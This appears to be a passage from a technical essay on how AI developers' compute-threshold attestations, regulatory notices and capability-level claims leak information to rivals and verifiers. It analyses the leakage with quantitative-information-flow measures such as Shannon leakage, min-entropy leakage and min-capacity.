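A penalty for watching limits what the police gain, but it does not necessarily save the stash. In a version where the police gain 1 from a successful raid, lose 1 from a failed raid and lose c for each period of watching, their expected gain approaches 1 − 7c. They give up only when c reaches 1/7. Below that, they do better to keep watching until they find the stash.

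Frequent change can even help the attacker. In the last game there are five buildings with 24 floors each, and each floor number belongs to a different gang. A gang always keeps its stash on its own floor but moves it between buildings in an order that no other gang uses. The police know all these orders. Each time they watch, they have a one in two chance of seeing which building holds the stash, and they never see the floor. If the stash stayed in one building, watching would never raise their chance of raiding the right floor above one in 24. But each move they observe rules out some of the gangs, and once they know the gang they know the floor. If every watch revealed the building, they would need four observations to identify a gang that moves its stash at every step and twenty to identify one that moves it at every fifth step.

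*Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions* (Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks, 2017) explains this by separating a secret from the strategy that produces it. Suppose a password has two possible values. One user always picks the same value, and an attacker thinks each value is equally likely to be that user's favourite. Another user picks at random every time. At first, the attacker has an even chance of guessing either user's password. Learning the users' habits lets the attacker guess the first user's password with certainty but doesn't improve the odds of guessing the second's. The paper calls protection that comes from the attacker's ignorance of the habit "security by aggregation", and protection that comes from real randomness "security by strategy".

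A running compute total mostly has the weaker protection, security by aggregation. The total changes every second, but its pace depends largely on the size of the cluster, and a verifier that learns the pace can estimate past and future totals. Pauses, failed runs and new chips make the total less predictable, as does a new training run, which starts from zero. But if the new run uses the same cluster, the verifier already has a good estimate of the pace. Repeated answers therefore reveal the most about developers who follow a regular plan.

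### Rules that create such series

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission when the model meets the Act's criterion for systemic risk, or when it becomes known that it will. The provider must file without delay and within two weeks at the latest. The Act presumes that a model meets the criterion if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. If the provider files only after the model crosses that threshold, the notice dates the crossing to within 14 days.

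For a large run, this date reveals little about the rate. At the pace in the earlier example, a run passes 10^25 FLOP after 12 to 15 days, so a notice in the following two weeks mostly reveals that the run has recently begun. The notice could give a verifier the start date needed to interpret a later crossing of 10^26. A developer planning such a run knows in advance that it will pass 10^25, so it may give notice before the crossing and reveal the plan instead.

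The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies report every quarter on large training runs and computing clusters (Federal Register, 11 September 2024). A company would have had to email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same would have applied to acquiring a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that limit, running at 40% of its maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

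Because each notice covered the next six months, comparing consecutive notices would have shown roughly when a planned run was likely to begin. The filing dates were 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The January notice covered the period to 15 July, and the April notice covered the period to 15 October. A planned run that appeared in the April notice but not in the January one would probably begin between 15 July and 15 October. Anyone who saw both notices would learn this three to six months ahead. The inference fails if the company made or changed its plans between the filings.

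After a company filed a notice, BIS would have sent it detailed questions to answer within 30 days, so BIS would have had little reason to infer anything from filing dates. The risk came from outsiders who might learn when a company filed without seeing what it wrote. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and planned to treat it as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits publication unless the President finds that secrecy is contrary to the national defence.

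A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The answers could switch between "activity" and "no activity", unlike answers about a running total. Eight quarters of such answers have 256 possible patterns, or up to eight bits, compared with nine patterns and up to 3.2 bits for a running total. In practice, a company that trains large models continuously would probably report activity every quarter, so its answers would reveal almost nothing. Seven confirmations in a row from a company that had once trained a model above the limit would be much more informative. They would show that, on each filing date, the company had no such run planned for the next six months, and together they would cover two years.

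Industry objected to the frequency because of the work involved. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), the trade association (CCIA) asked for reports every six or twelve months, arguing that BIS had vastly underestimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. To protect secrecy, CCIA asked for a safer channel than email and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. It did not mention that less frequent reports would also reveal less. With half-yearly notices, an outsider could have dated a newly planned run only to within six months.

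The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* shows the proposal as the only document in its docket. The proposal has also lost its legal basis, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls "now-repealed". The quarterly scheme therefore produced no series of answers to study.

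### Longer periods and later publication

A regulator can reduce the leakage by asking less often. The table shows how much this would help for the run in the earlier example, which crosses 10^26 FLOP during its fifth month. The rate is the average that a verifier can infer if it knows the start date.

| Reports | Possible patterns in a year | Limit on leakage (bits) | Inferred rate (10^25 FLOP a month) |
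|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 13 | 3.7 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Quarterly | 5 | 2.3 | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| Half-yearly | 3 | 1.6 | at least 1.7 |
| Yearly | 2 | 1.0 | at least 0.8 |

Quarterly reports reveal at most 1.4 fewer bits than monthly reports, but they increase the verifier's uncertainty about the rate from 25% to a factor of two. With half-yearly reports, the verifier can no longer put an upper limit on the rate, because the run might have crossed the threshold on its first day.

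Longer reporting periods also make estimates of the growth rate less precise. If a developer reports every six months and its answers for 10^25 and 10^26 change three reports apart, it crossed the two thresholds between one and two years apart. The annual growth factor is then between 3.2 and 10. Quarterly reports showing the same 18-month gap would narrow that range to between 3.7 and 6.3.

Delaying publication makes the answers older but doesn't hide when the crossing happened. If a regulator publishes all twelve monthly answers together a year later, they still form one of 13 patterns and still show the month of any crossing. A rival might learn today that a developer's largest run passed 10^26 a year ago. If the largest run grows by a factor of 3.7 to 6.3 a year, the rival can place the current figure between 3.7 and 6.3 × 10^26. A two-year delay widens that range to between 1.4 and 4.0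 × 10^27. To hide the month, the regulator has to publish something coarser, such as a single statement of whether the run crossed the threshold during the year. That reduces the 13 patterns to two, the same as yearly reporting.

The drawback of asking less often is that the regulator finds out later. At 2.0 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP a month, a run that crosses 10^26 just after a yearly report could reach 3.4 to 4.0 × 10^26 before the next one. The developer could avoid that delay by promptly notifying the regulator in confidence and making a public statement once a year. It would then depend on the regulator to keep the notices and their arrival dates secret.

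## What compute and capability claims reveal together

A developer usually has to report more about a model than its compute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties such as those in the EU AI Act, relies on compute thresholds, while the company's own safety rules depend on what a model can do. A developer can therefore make both kinds of claim about one model, and an outsider who combines them can learn things that neither reveals alone.

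### Turning a capability into a yes/no claim

Compute can be counted in FLOPs, but capability has no natural unit, so developers either choose a test and set a pass mark or define a risk level in words.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, includes several pass marks. One is for a biology test in which the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through receptors from 35 mammals, and its predictions are compared with laboratory measurements. OpenAI set an "indicative threshold" of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43. If OpenAI had published only "below the threshold", outsiders could not have told whether Astra had missed it narrowly or by a wide margin.

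A verifier who can change the pass mark can find a score with the same halving search that works for compute. Test scores are easier to find because they have fewer possible values. In another test in the Astra report, models try to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Astra fixed 32, or 78.05%. There are 42 possible scores, so six yes/no answers are always enough. For Astra, five would be enough: at least 21 (yes), at least 31 (yes), at least 36 (no), at least 33 (no), at least 32 (yes).

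Pass marks also change for reasons other than a planned search. In the Astra report, OpenAI retired two biology tests, partly because it had found flaws in them, and introduced new tests with new pass marks. A verifier that collects pass/fail results on the old and new tests learns several things about closely related abilities, but it can't treat the results as if they were all about the same number.

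A named risk level describes what a model can do in the world. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains and defines two thresholds in each:

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a biological threat without human help |
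| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks at scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

These levels depend on judgement. In OpenAI's own trials, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI weighed the evidence and concluded that Astra is at Critical. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed test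 score is above a pass mark, but it can't show that experts weighed mixed results correctly. An outsider who hears only "Critical" can't tell which of the definition's two conditions the model met, so the label reveals less about any one ability than a pass mark would.

### Three domains with three levels

In each of the three domains, a model is below High, at High or at Critical. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, so knowing a model's level in every domain gives at most log2(27), or about 4.75, bits of information about it. This is less than the six bits that six independent yes/no thresholds could give, because a model at Critical has necessarily passed High.

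An outsider usually learns less than that, because it can guess most of the levels. If it is 80% sure of the level in each domain, divides the remaining 20% equally between the other two levels, and treats the domains as independent, it learns 2.8 bits on average.

Adding domains raises the limit quickly. The framework also lists five "Research Categories" that have no High or Critical levels, such as nuclear and radiological risks and the ability to replicate without human help. If OpenAI published a yes/no verdict on each, there would be 27 × 32 = 864 combinations, or 9.75 bits.

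The limit applies to each model separately. Twelve models graded in a year could reveal up to 57 bits, since a small model can have a lower level than the large one before it. If the developer instead reported only its highest level to date in each domain, twelve reports could reveal at most 19.5 bits, because that level, like a running compute total, never falls.

OpenAI may change the levels. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version.

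### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity announcements are a real series of capability claims. The website AI Productivity traces the company's safeguards for high cyber capability back to GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from February. GPT-5.6 Sol was also at the High level. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and published the system card two days later.

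Outsiders can use these announcements to date events inside OpenAI. The notice of 7 August mentions evaluations from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached "last night", which puts the decision on 6 August. The model launched four weeks later. A rival that hears a similar warning about another model might expect a launch about a month later, though it would have only one case to go on.

The step from High to Critical took about seven months, but we can infer little from this about how fast OpenAI's models are improving. High and Critical have no known ratio between them, as two compute thresholds do, so the dates can't be converted into a growth rate. The dates also depend on when OpenAI finished and tested each model. There will be no later step to measure unless the rewritten framework adds a level above Critical.

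Precautionary answers make the dates less certain, because a model that a developer treats as High out of caution may be at that level or just below it. If OpenAI had applied the February safeguards as a precaution, its models might have reached High later than February, and the move from High to Critical would then have taken less than seven months.

The phrase "cannot rule out" has the same effect one level up. Suppose an outsider thinks a new model is equally likely to be at Critical or below it, and the developer would say "cannot rule out" about every model that turns out to be Critical and about 40% of those that don't. Hearing the phrase raises the outsider's estimate from 50% to 71%, whereas a plain "yes" would raise it to 100%. On average, the outsider learns 0.4 bits from the developer's answer, compared with one bit from a plain yes or no.

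This protects the developer only when the answer is "cannot rule out". If the developer instead rules Critical out, the outsider knows the model is below the threshold. The protection also ends if a definite answer follows, as it did for Astra within four weeks. To get this protection, the developer must apply strict safeguards to models that may not need them.

Those safeguards can reveal the level even if the developer announces nothing. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model at Critical and a halt to further development until the company has specified suitable ones. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. An employee or testing partner who noticed such a pause could guess the reason, but not with certainty. In its 18 August statement, OpenAI attributed the urgency of its new safeguards to both the evidence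 about Astra and a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

### Inferring training efficiency

If a developer proves that its model took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train and passes a test that other developers' models pass only at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then the model needed 5 to 50 times less compute than theirs. Rivals would like to know this ratio because it measures how good the developer's methods are.

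Compute and capability claims can reveal more together than separately. Suppose a developer's compute is either low or high, its methods are either ordinary or unusually good, and a rival considers all four combinations equally likely. A model passes the test if its compute is high or its methods are good. The rival learns nothing about the methods from the compute claim alone. A pass alone raises the chance of good methods from one half to two thirds, since high compute could also explain it. If the rival learns that compute was low and the model passed, it knows that the methods are good.

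In the numerical example, whenever the compute range narrows, the efficiency range narrows by the same factor. If the developer's answer to one more question shows that its compute was below 3.16 × 10^25, the developer must have been 16 to 50 times more efficient.

If a model trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP instead fails the same test, its training was less than five times as efficient as the other developers'.

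The reference figure is the weak point in these calculations. If the smallest model known to pass used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the largest known to fail used 2 × 10^26, an ordinary developer might have needed anything in between. The efficiency range in the first example would then be 2 to 50. The developer being assessed may also have trained its model specifically for the test, in which case passing would be little evidence about its methods in general.

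The same inference can help a regulator. A developer that disguised the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data could truthfully report a low compute count for the final run, which would then look unusually efficient. A claimed 50-fold efficiency gain would be a reason to inspect the run. Hiding the efficiency figure from the regulator would remove that warning, so the developer has a stronger case for hiding it from rivals than from the regulator.

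Rivals can already make a similar comparison for the cost of running models. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.1 Terra also meets the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI says Terra performs on par with Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks, at one-tenth of the price per token (a token is a chunk of text that a model reads or writes). Rivals can infer that OpenAI probably learned within two months to deliver much of Astra's ability far more cheaply. They can't be sure how much its costs fell, because OpenAI sets its prices and could sell below cost.

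### Chips, utilisation, time and FLOP

A training run's total compute, measured in FLOP, is the product of four numbers: how many chips it used, each chip's maximum speed, the share of that speed it achieved (its utilisation), and how long it ran. The chip maker usually publishes the maximum speed, so anyone who knows three of the remaining quantities (chips, utilisation, time and total FLOP) can calculate the fourth.

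Press reports can supply one of them. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that Astra was trained on over 100,000 GPUs, a common type of AI chip, at a site in Texas. Take a hypothetical run with exactly 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same equation underlies the chip count that a verifier can infer from a crossing date. It also works in other directions:

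- If the total is below 10^26 and the utilisation is 40%, the run lasted at most 29 days.
- If the total is 2 × 10^26 and the run lasted 100 days, the utilisation was 23%.

A rival can infer a developer's chip utilisation without exact figures. Suppose it knows the number of chips and that they ran for 100 days, and thinks utilisation was between 30% and 50%. It can then calculate that total compute was between 2.6 and 4.3 × 10^26. If the developer proves that the total was below 3 × 10^26, utilisation must have been below 35%. The proof therefore reveals how well the developer's software uses its chips, even though it doesn't mention utilisation.

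The rival's uncertainties multiply, so if it knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.2, the length of the run to within 1.1 and the utilisation to within 1.67, it knows the total compute to within a factor of 2.2. A proven compute threshold inside that range would narrow it further and rule out some combinations of chip count, run length and utilisation.

Under OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in AI self-improvement is to produce an advance equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and to keep up that pace for several months. A developer that announced it had reached Critical this way would also be telling its rivals how quickly to expect its next models.

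### Collateral leakage

A claim about one secret also tells an outsider something about another if the outsider knows how the two are related. Research on quantitative information flow, which measures how much a system reveals about its secrets, calls this collateral leakage. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem to the statistician Tore Dalenius. He proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it, and later argued that this was infeasible.

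In their example, each password is a single letter, A, B or C. Two users each change their password, and an attacker looking over their shoulders then sees one letter that is not the new password. One user picked the new letter at random and may have kept the old one, while the other had to choose a different letter. The attacker has ruled out one letter for each user, and so knows equally much about both new passwords.

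Now suppose that each user's old password still protects another account. The attacker learns nothing about the first user's other account. For the second user, the letter the attacker saw now has a one in two chance of being the old password, up from one in three, because the new password had to differ from the old one. The other two letters have a one in four chance each. The attacker is therefore more likely to guess the password to the second user's other account, although nobody logged into it.

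Bordenabe and colleagues calculate collateral leakage by working out how the answers depend on the related secret. They combine two sets of probabilities: how likely each value of the known secret (the one the answers describe) is for each value of the related secret, and how likely each answer is for each value of the known secret. They prove that leakage about the related secret can never exceed the maximum possible leakage about the known secret. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which other secrets an outsider might connect to its claims.

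A single threshold attestation can therefore reveal at most one bit about the size of a developer's cluster, its budget or anything else, and it usually reveals less. Suppose a rival thinks the cluster is equally likely to be small or large, and that a training run's compute is equally likely to be below or above the threshold. If 80% of runs above the threshold come from large clusters and 80% of runs below it come from small ones, the attestation raises the rival's chance of guessing the cluster size from 50% to 80%, a gain of about 0.28 bits.

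The limit also covers several secrets at once. A yes/no answer that reveals something about both the cluster and the budget still gives the rival at most one bit about the two combined.

A developer can add the limits on what each claim reveals to get a limit for all of them together. One compute threshold and a full set of levels in three domains have 2 × 27 = 54 possible outcomes, so together they reveal at most 5.75 bits about any secret, including training efficiency. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) derives more general limits on a whole system's leakage from the leakage of its parts, because direct calculation becomes laborious for large systems.

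Collateral leakage can cross between organisations. Bordenabe and colleagues mention that encryption keys at unrelated sites turned out to share prime numbers, so information about one key could endanger another. AI developers who buy the same chips or hire each other's engineers may be similarly exposed. If one proves that it reached a certain capability with little compute, outsiders will raise their estimates of what the others can do.

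How much an outsider learns depends on whether the relationship it assumes is real, such as that a model much better at hacking will also be much better at biology. In the Astra report, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets in an internal security test, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. Yet the two models scored almost the same on the coronavirus test, and Astra did slightly worse on a test of DNA design. On two other biology tests, Astra did get the highest scores the nonprofit SecureBio has recorded so far. An outsider who inferred a big jump in biology from the Critical cyber level would have been wrong on some of the evidence.

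### Public estimates

An outsider may have a good estimate of a model's secret compute before the developer proves anything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes compute estimates for many well-known models, and these narrow the outsider's prior.

Suppose a public estimate puts a model's compute at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and is correct to within a factor of three. The total is then between 0.67 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and a verifier needs eight yes/no answers to find it to within 1%. A verifier that starts with a range of 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP needs ten.

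The estimate also lowers the leakage from a fixed threshold. If the verifier spreads its belief evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, it thinks there is an 18% chance that the total is below 10^26, so the answer reveals 0.7 bits on average instead of one. Leakage can therefore be low because the secret was already largely public, and a developer that looks only at its own claims' leakage will overestimate how much of the secret is left.

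A proof that contradicts an outside estimate can also reveal something about other models, because estimators often make the same assumptions about utilisation or run length for many developers. If a developer proves that a model estimated at 2 × 10^26 took less than 10^26, estimators have reason to revise those assumptions, and therefore their estimates for models whose developers have proved nothing.

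## How leakage is measured

The number of bits leaked depends on how leakage is defined. In the cluster example, a threshold attestation raised a rival's chance of guessing whether a cluster was small or large from 50% to 80%. That is 0.28 bits if leakage is the average drop in the rival's uncertainty, and 0.68 bits if it is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the chance of a correct guess grew. A developer who wants to cap leakage has to choose between these measures, because some questions leak little by one and a lot by the other.

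### The channel

Quantitative information flow starts with the secret's possible values and the verifier's prior, where π(x) is the probability that the secret is x. Researchers describe the system that answers questions as a table called a channel, with one row for each possible secret and one column for each possible answer. The entry C(x, y) is the probability of answer y when the secret is x, so every row adds to 1.

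This is the channel for an attestation with a threshold of 10^26, next to an invented prior over three possible counts:

| Secret count (FLOP) | Prior | Answer "below" | Answer "at or above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Every probability in an honest threshold proof's channel is zero or one, because the count determines the answer. If the system sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, some of the probabilities would be fractions.

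When answer y arrives, the verifier updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

π(x | y) = π(x) × C(x, y) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the overall probability of answer y, the sum of π(x) × C(x, y) over all possible secrets x. In the table, "at or above" has a probability of 0.5. A verifier who hears that answer assigns 60% probability to 2 × 10^26 and 40% to 5 × 10^26. A verifier who hears "below" knows the count.

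The columns have to cover everything the verifier can observe. *Quantitative Information Flow*, a set of lecture slides by Gaboardi and Stoughton, gives the example of a malicious medical program that prints a patient's state as "Florida" if the patient has diabetes and "FL" if not. Anyone who knows how the program works can tell the diagnosis from the spelling. In the same way, if a developer's proofs take longer to arrive when the count is close to the limit, the channel has more than two columns.

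### Shannon leakage

The oldest measure uses Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = sum over x of π(x) × log2(1/π(x))

The lecture *Quantitative Information Leakage* explains that Shannon entropy suits an attacker who can ask any question of the form "is the secret in this group?" and wants to find the secret in as few questions as possible on average. If ten halvings divide the compute range into 1,024 equally likely parts, the entropy is 10 bits.

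Shannon leakage is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, with each answer weighted by its probability. If the secret determines the answer, there is a shortcut, because the leakage equals the entropy of the answer itself. A yes/no answer that has probability p of being "yes" therefore leaks

p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)) bits.

Asking whether the secret is in the top half of the 1,024 parts leaks exactly 1 bit. Asking whether it is in the single top part leaks 0.011 bits on average. The answer is "yes" one time in 1,024, which gives the verifier all 10 bits. Otherwise the verifier rules out only one part, which is worth 0.0014 bits.

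The same calculation shows why passwords work. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) considers a program that checks a guess against a 64-bit password. If all passwords are equally likely, one check leaks about 3.5 × 10^-18 bits. If the attacker already gives its guess an even chance of being right, the check leaks one bit.

### The chance of guessing in one try

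Shannon entropy can be high even when the secret is easy to guess. Suppose a verifier gives one of the 1,024 parts a 50% chance and spreads the other 50% evenly over the rest. The verifier's best single guess is right half the time. The entropy is still 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely values, where a single guess is right one time in 64.

Bayes vulnerability measures that chance directly. It is the chance that the verifier guesses the secret correctly in one try, which before any answer is just the largest prior probability:

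V(π) = largest π(x)

After an answer, the verifier guesses whichever value now looks most likely. Averaged over the possible answers, its chance of success is

V(π, C) = sum over y of the largest π(x) × C(x, y) in column y.

Min-entropy leakage is log2 of V(π, C) / V(π), the factor by which the answers raise the chance of a correct guess. In the three-row table, the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, a factor of 1.6. The min-entropy leakage is therefore 0.68 bits, while the Shannon leakage is exactly 1 bit.

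If the secret is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 parts, the verifier has a 1/1,024 chance of guessing the right part before any answer. Learning which half holds the secret doubles that chance to 1/512, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit. Asking only whether the secret is in the top part also leaks exactly 1 bit. With probability 1/1,024 the answer is "yes" and the guess is certain to be right. With probability 1,023/1,024 the answer is "no" and the guess has a 1/1,023 chance of being right. The overall chance of a correct guess is 2/1,024, which is again 1/512. Min-entropy leakage is therefore the same for a 1/1,024 chance of revealing the exact part as for the certainty of revealing the correct half.

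The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 that researchers should stop relying on Shannon leakage for security, and he made the case with two short programs, which Gaboardi and Stoughton write out. Each takes a secret whole number, chosen at random, and prints something. For a 64-bit secret they work like this:

- The all-or-nothing program checks whether the secret is divisible by 8. If it is, the program prints the whole secret. If not, it prints 1.
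- The steady program always prints the last nine binary digits of the secret.

On Shannon's measure, the steady program leaks slightly more than the all-or-nothing program, 9 bits compared with 8.2. But someone who has seen the output can guess the secret correctly one time in eight with the all-or-nothing program, and only one time in 2^55, or about 36 million billion, with the steady one. Min-entropy leakage is 61 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 bits for the steady one.

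Mestel explains that the Shannon measure is a poor measure of leakage because it describes the average over very many uses of a channel. That average matters to an engineer sending long messages over a noisy line, but an attacker usually sees only one output or a few.

Rules for AI reporting could have the same weakness. Suppose a treaty required developers to publish the exact compute of one training run in eight, chosen at random, and nothing about the others. If a run's compute is equally likely to fall in any of 1,024 parts of the range, this rule leaks 1.25 bits per run on Shannon's measure and 7 bits on min-entropy. Three halving questions leak 3 bits on either measure.

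### Guesses that are nearly right

A verifier may not care about naming the exact part. Gaboardi and Stoughton show the difficulty by comparing the all-or-nothing program with one that always reveals everything except the last three binary digits. Both give the attacker a one-in-eight chance of naming the secret in one try, so both leak 61 bits in min-entropy. Which is worse depends on what the attacker can do with the output. With eight tries, it always finds the secret if the program hides three digits, but still only about one time in eight if the program is all-or-nothing. If a wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains, the attacker does better with the all-or-nothing program, because it knows when it has the full secret and can choose not to guess otherwise.

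Gain functions express such differences. A gain function g(w, x) states what the verifier gains by making guess w when the secret is x. The g-vulnerability is the verifier's expected gain from its best guess, and g-leakage is log2 of the factor by which the answers raise it:

V_g(π) = largest, over guesses w, of the sum over x of π(x) × g(w, x)

V_g(π, C) = sum over y of the largest, over guesses w, of the sum over x of π(x) × C(x, y) × g(w, x)

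A gain of 1 for the exact secret and 0 for anything else gives Bayes vulnerability and min-entropy leakage again.

For compute, a more realistic gain function gives 1 for any guess within 10% of the true count and 0 otherwise. Each of the 1,024 parts spans about 0.9%, so a guess succeeds if it is at most ten parts away. Any guess away from the ends of the range covers 21 parts, so its initial chance of success is 21/1,024, or about 2%. Learning which half holds the secret doubles that chance, for a g-leakage of 1 bit. Asking whether the secret is in the single top part raises the chance only to 22/1,024, for a g-leakage of 0.067 bits.

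| Questions, with 1,024 equally likely parts | Shannon leakage (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Leakage for a guess within 10% (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it in the top half?" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Is it in the single top part?" | 0.011 | 1 | 0.067 |
| Five halvings | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten halvings | 10 | 10 | 5.6 |

After six halvings, 16 parts remain, and a guess in the middle of them is always within 10%. The other four answers don't help a verifier who needs only that accuracy, though one who wants the exact figure still needs them.

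### The worst case over all priors

All these measures depend on the prior, which the developer usually doesn't know. The standard solution is to use the largest leakage possible under any prior. For min-entropy leakage, that maximum is the min-capacity, which is calculated by adding up the largest entry in each column of the channel and taking log2 of the total.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose there are n equally likely secrets:

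1. Before any answer, the chance of a correct guess is 1/n.
2. After the answer, it is the sum over y of the largest (1/n) × C(x, y), which is 1/n times the sum of the column maxima.
3. Dividing the second chance by the first leaves the sum of the column maxima.

No other prior gives a larger factor. Let m be the largest prior probability. Replacing every π(x) with m can only increase the chance of a correct guess after the answer, so this chance is at most m times the sum of the column maxima. The chance before the answer was m, so the answer multiplies it by at most that sum. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) gives this proof and notes that Smith and Ziyuan Meng found the result independently.

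If the secret determines the answer, every column that can occur contains a 1, so the sum is the number of possible answers. This gives the limit that Mestel applies to series of reports, which is the logarithm of the number of patterns an observer could see. A threshold attestation has a min-capacity of 1 bit whatever its threshold. If the developer may also decline to answer, and declining doesn't always mean the same as one of the two answers, there are three possible outputs and the min-capacity is 1.58 bits.

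Min-capacity also limits every g-leakage when gains are never negative. In the formula for V_g(π, C), replacing each entry C(x, y) with the largest entry in its column cannot reduce the total, and the result is the sum of the column maxima times V_g(π). *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) calls this the "Miracle Theorem". It means that a single threshold attestation can at most double a verifier's expected gain, averaged over the possible outcomes, whatever the verifier believed beforehand and whatever it wants to know.

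Software can do this calculation because it consists of counting outputs. Heusser and Malacaria used a model checker, a tool that searches through a program's possible runs, to look for more than a chosen number of different outputs. They tried this on four reported leaks in the Linux kernel and, for three of them, also proved that the official patch had removed the leak. A developer can do the count on paper for a planned set of claims by listing the possible patterns of answers.

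The worst case of Shannon leakage, the Shannon capacity, is never larger than the min-capacity. The two are equal when the secret determines the answer, but can differ when answers are random. Braun and colleagues compare two systems that report which of three values a secret has, each correct two times in three. When the first is wrong, it names either of the other values equally often. When the second is wrong, it always names the next value in a fixed cycle, so each of its answers rules out one value. Both have a min-capacity of 1 bit, but the first has a Shannon capacity of 0.33 bits and the second 0.67. A verifier with only one guess gains nothing from knowing the ruled-out value, but one who can keep investigating benefits from it.

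### Adding up several questions

A developer can add the min-capacities of separate claims, as in the example with one compute threshold and three capability domains, to get an upper bound on their combined leakage. When a verifier sees two answers, the combined channel has a column for each pair of answers, and each entry is the product of the entries for the separate answers. The largest entry in a combined column cannot exceed the product of the largest entries in the two corresponding separate columns, so the sum of the column maxima is at most the product of the two separate sums. Taking logarithms shows that the combined min-capacity is at most the sum of the separate min-capacities.

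This requires, as Kawamoto and colleagues state explicitly, that the outcome of one channel not influence the outcome of the other once the secret is given. Honest threshold proofs always satisfy this condition because the count determines their answers. Randomized answers may not. Suppose a developer flips a coin, gives the true answer on heads and the opposite answer on tails, and later publishes the result of the flip. Each release alone reveals nothing and so has a capacity of zero, but together they reveal the true answer, which is one bit.

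The limit still holds if the verifier chooses its second question after seeing the first answer, provided the developer counts the largest capacity among all the questions the verifier might choose.

The capacities of individual threshold questions often add up to much more than their joint capacity. Ten questions that compare one count with different fixed thresholds have capacities that total 10 bits, but their answers can form only 11 patterns, so their joint capacity is about 3.5 bits. When the questions are about separate secrets, such as the compute of two unrelated models, the joint capacity equals the sum.

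A developer should add capacities rather than the leakages it calculates for one prior. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70% chance that a model had low compute and low capability, and a 10% chance of each of the other three combinations. Either a compute claim or a capability claim alone raises the rival's chance of guessing the combination from 70% to 80%, which is a min-entropy leakage of 0.19 bits. Both claims together raise the chance to 100%, which is a leakage of 0.51 bits, more than the 0.39 bits from adding the separate leakages. Adding the capacities gives a valid limit of 2 bits.

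### Surprising answers

The leakage measures so far are averages over all the answers the developer might have given. The verifier may learn much more or much less than the average from any one answer. An honest yes/no answer contains log2(1/p) bits of information, where p is the probability the verifier had assigned to that answer.

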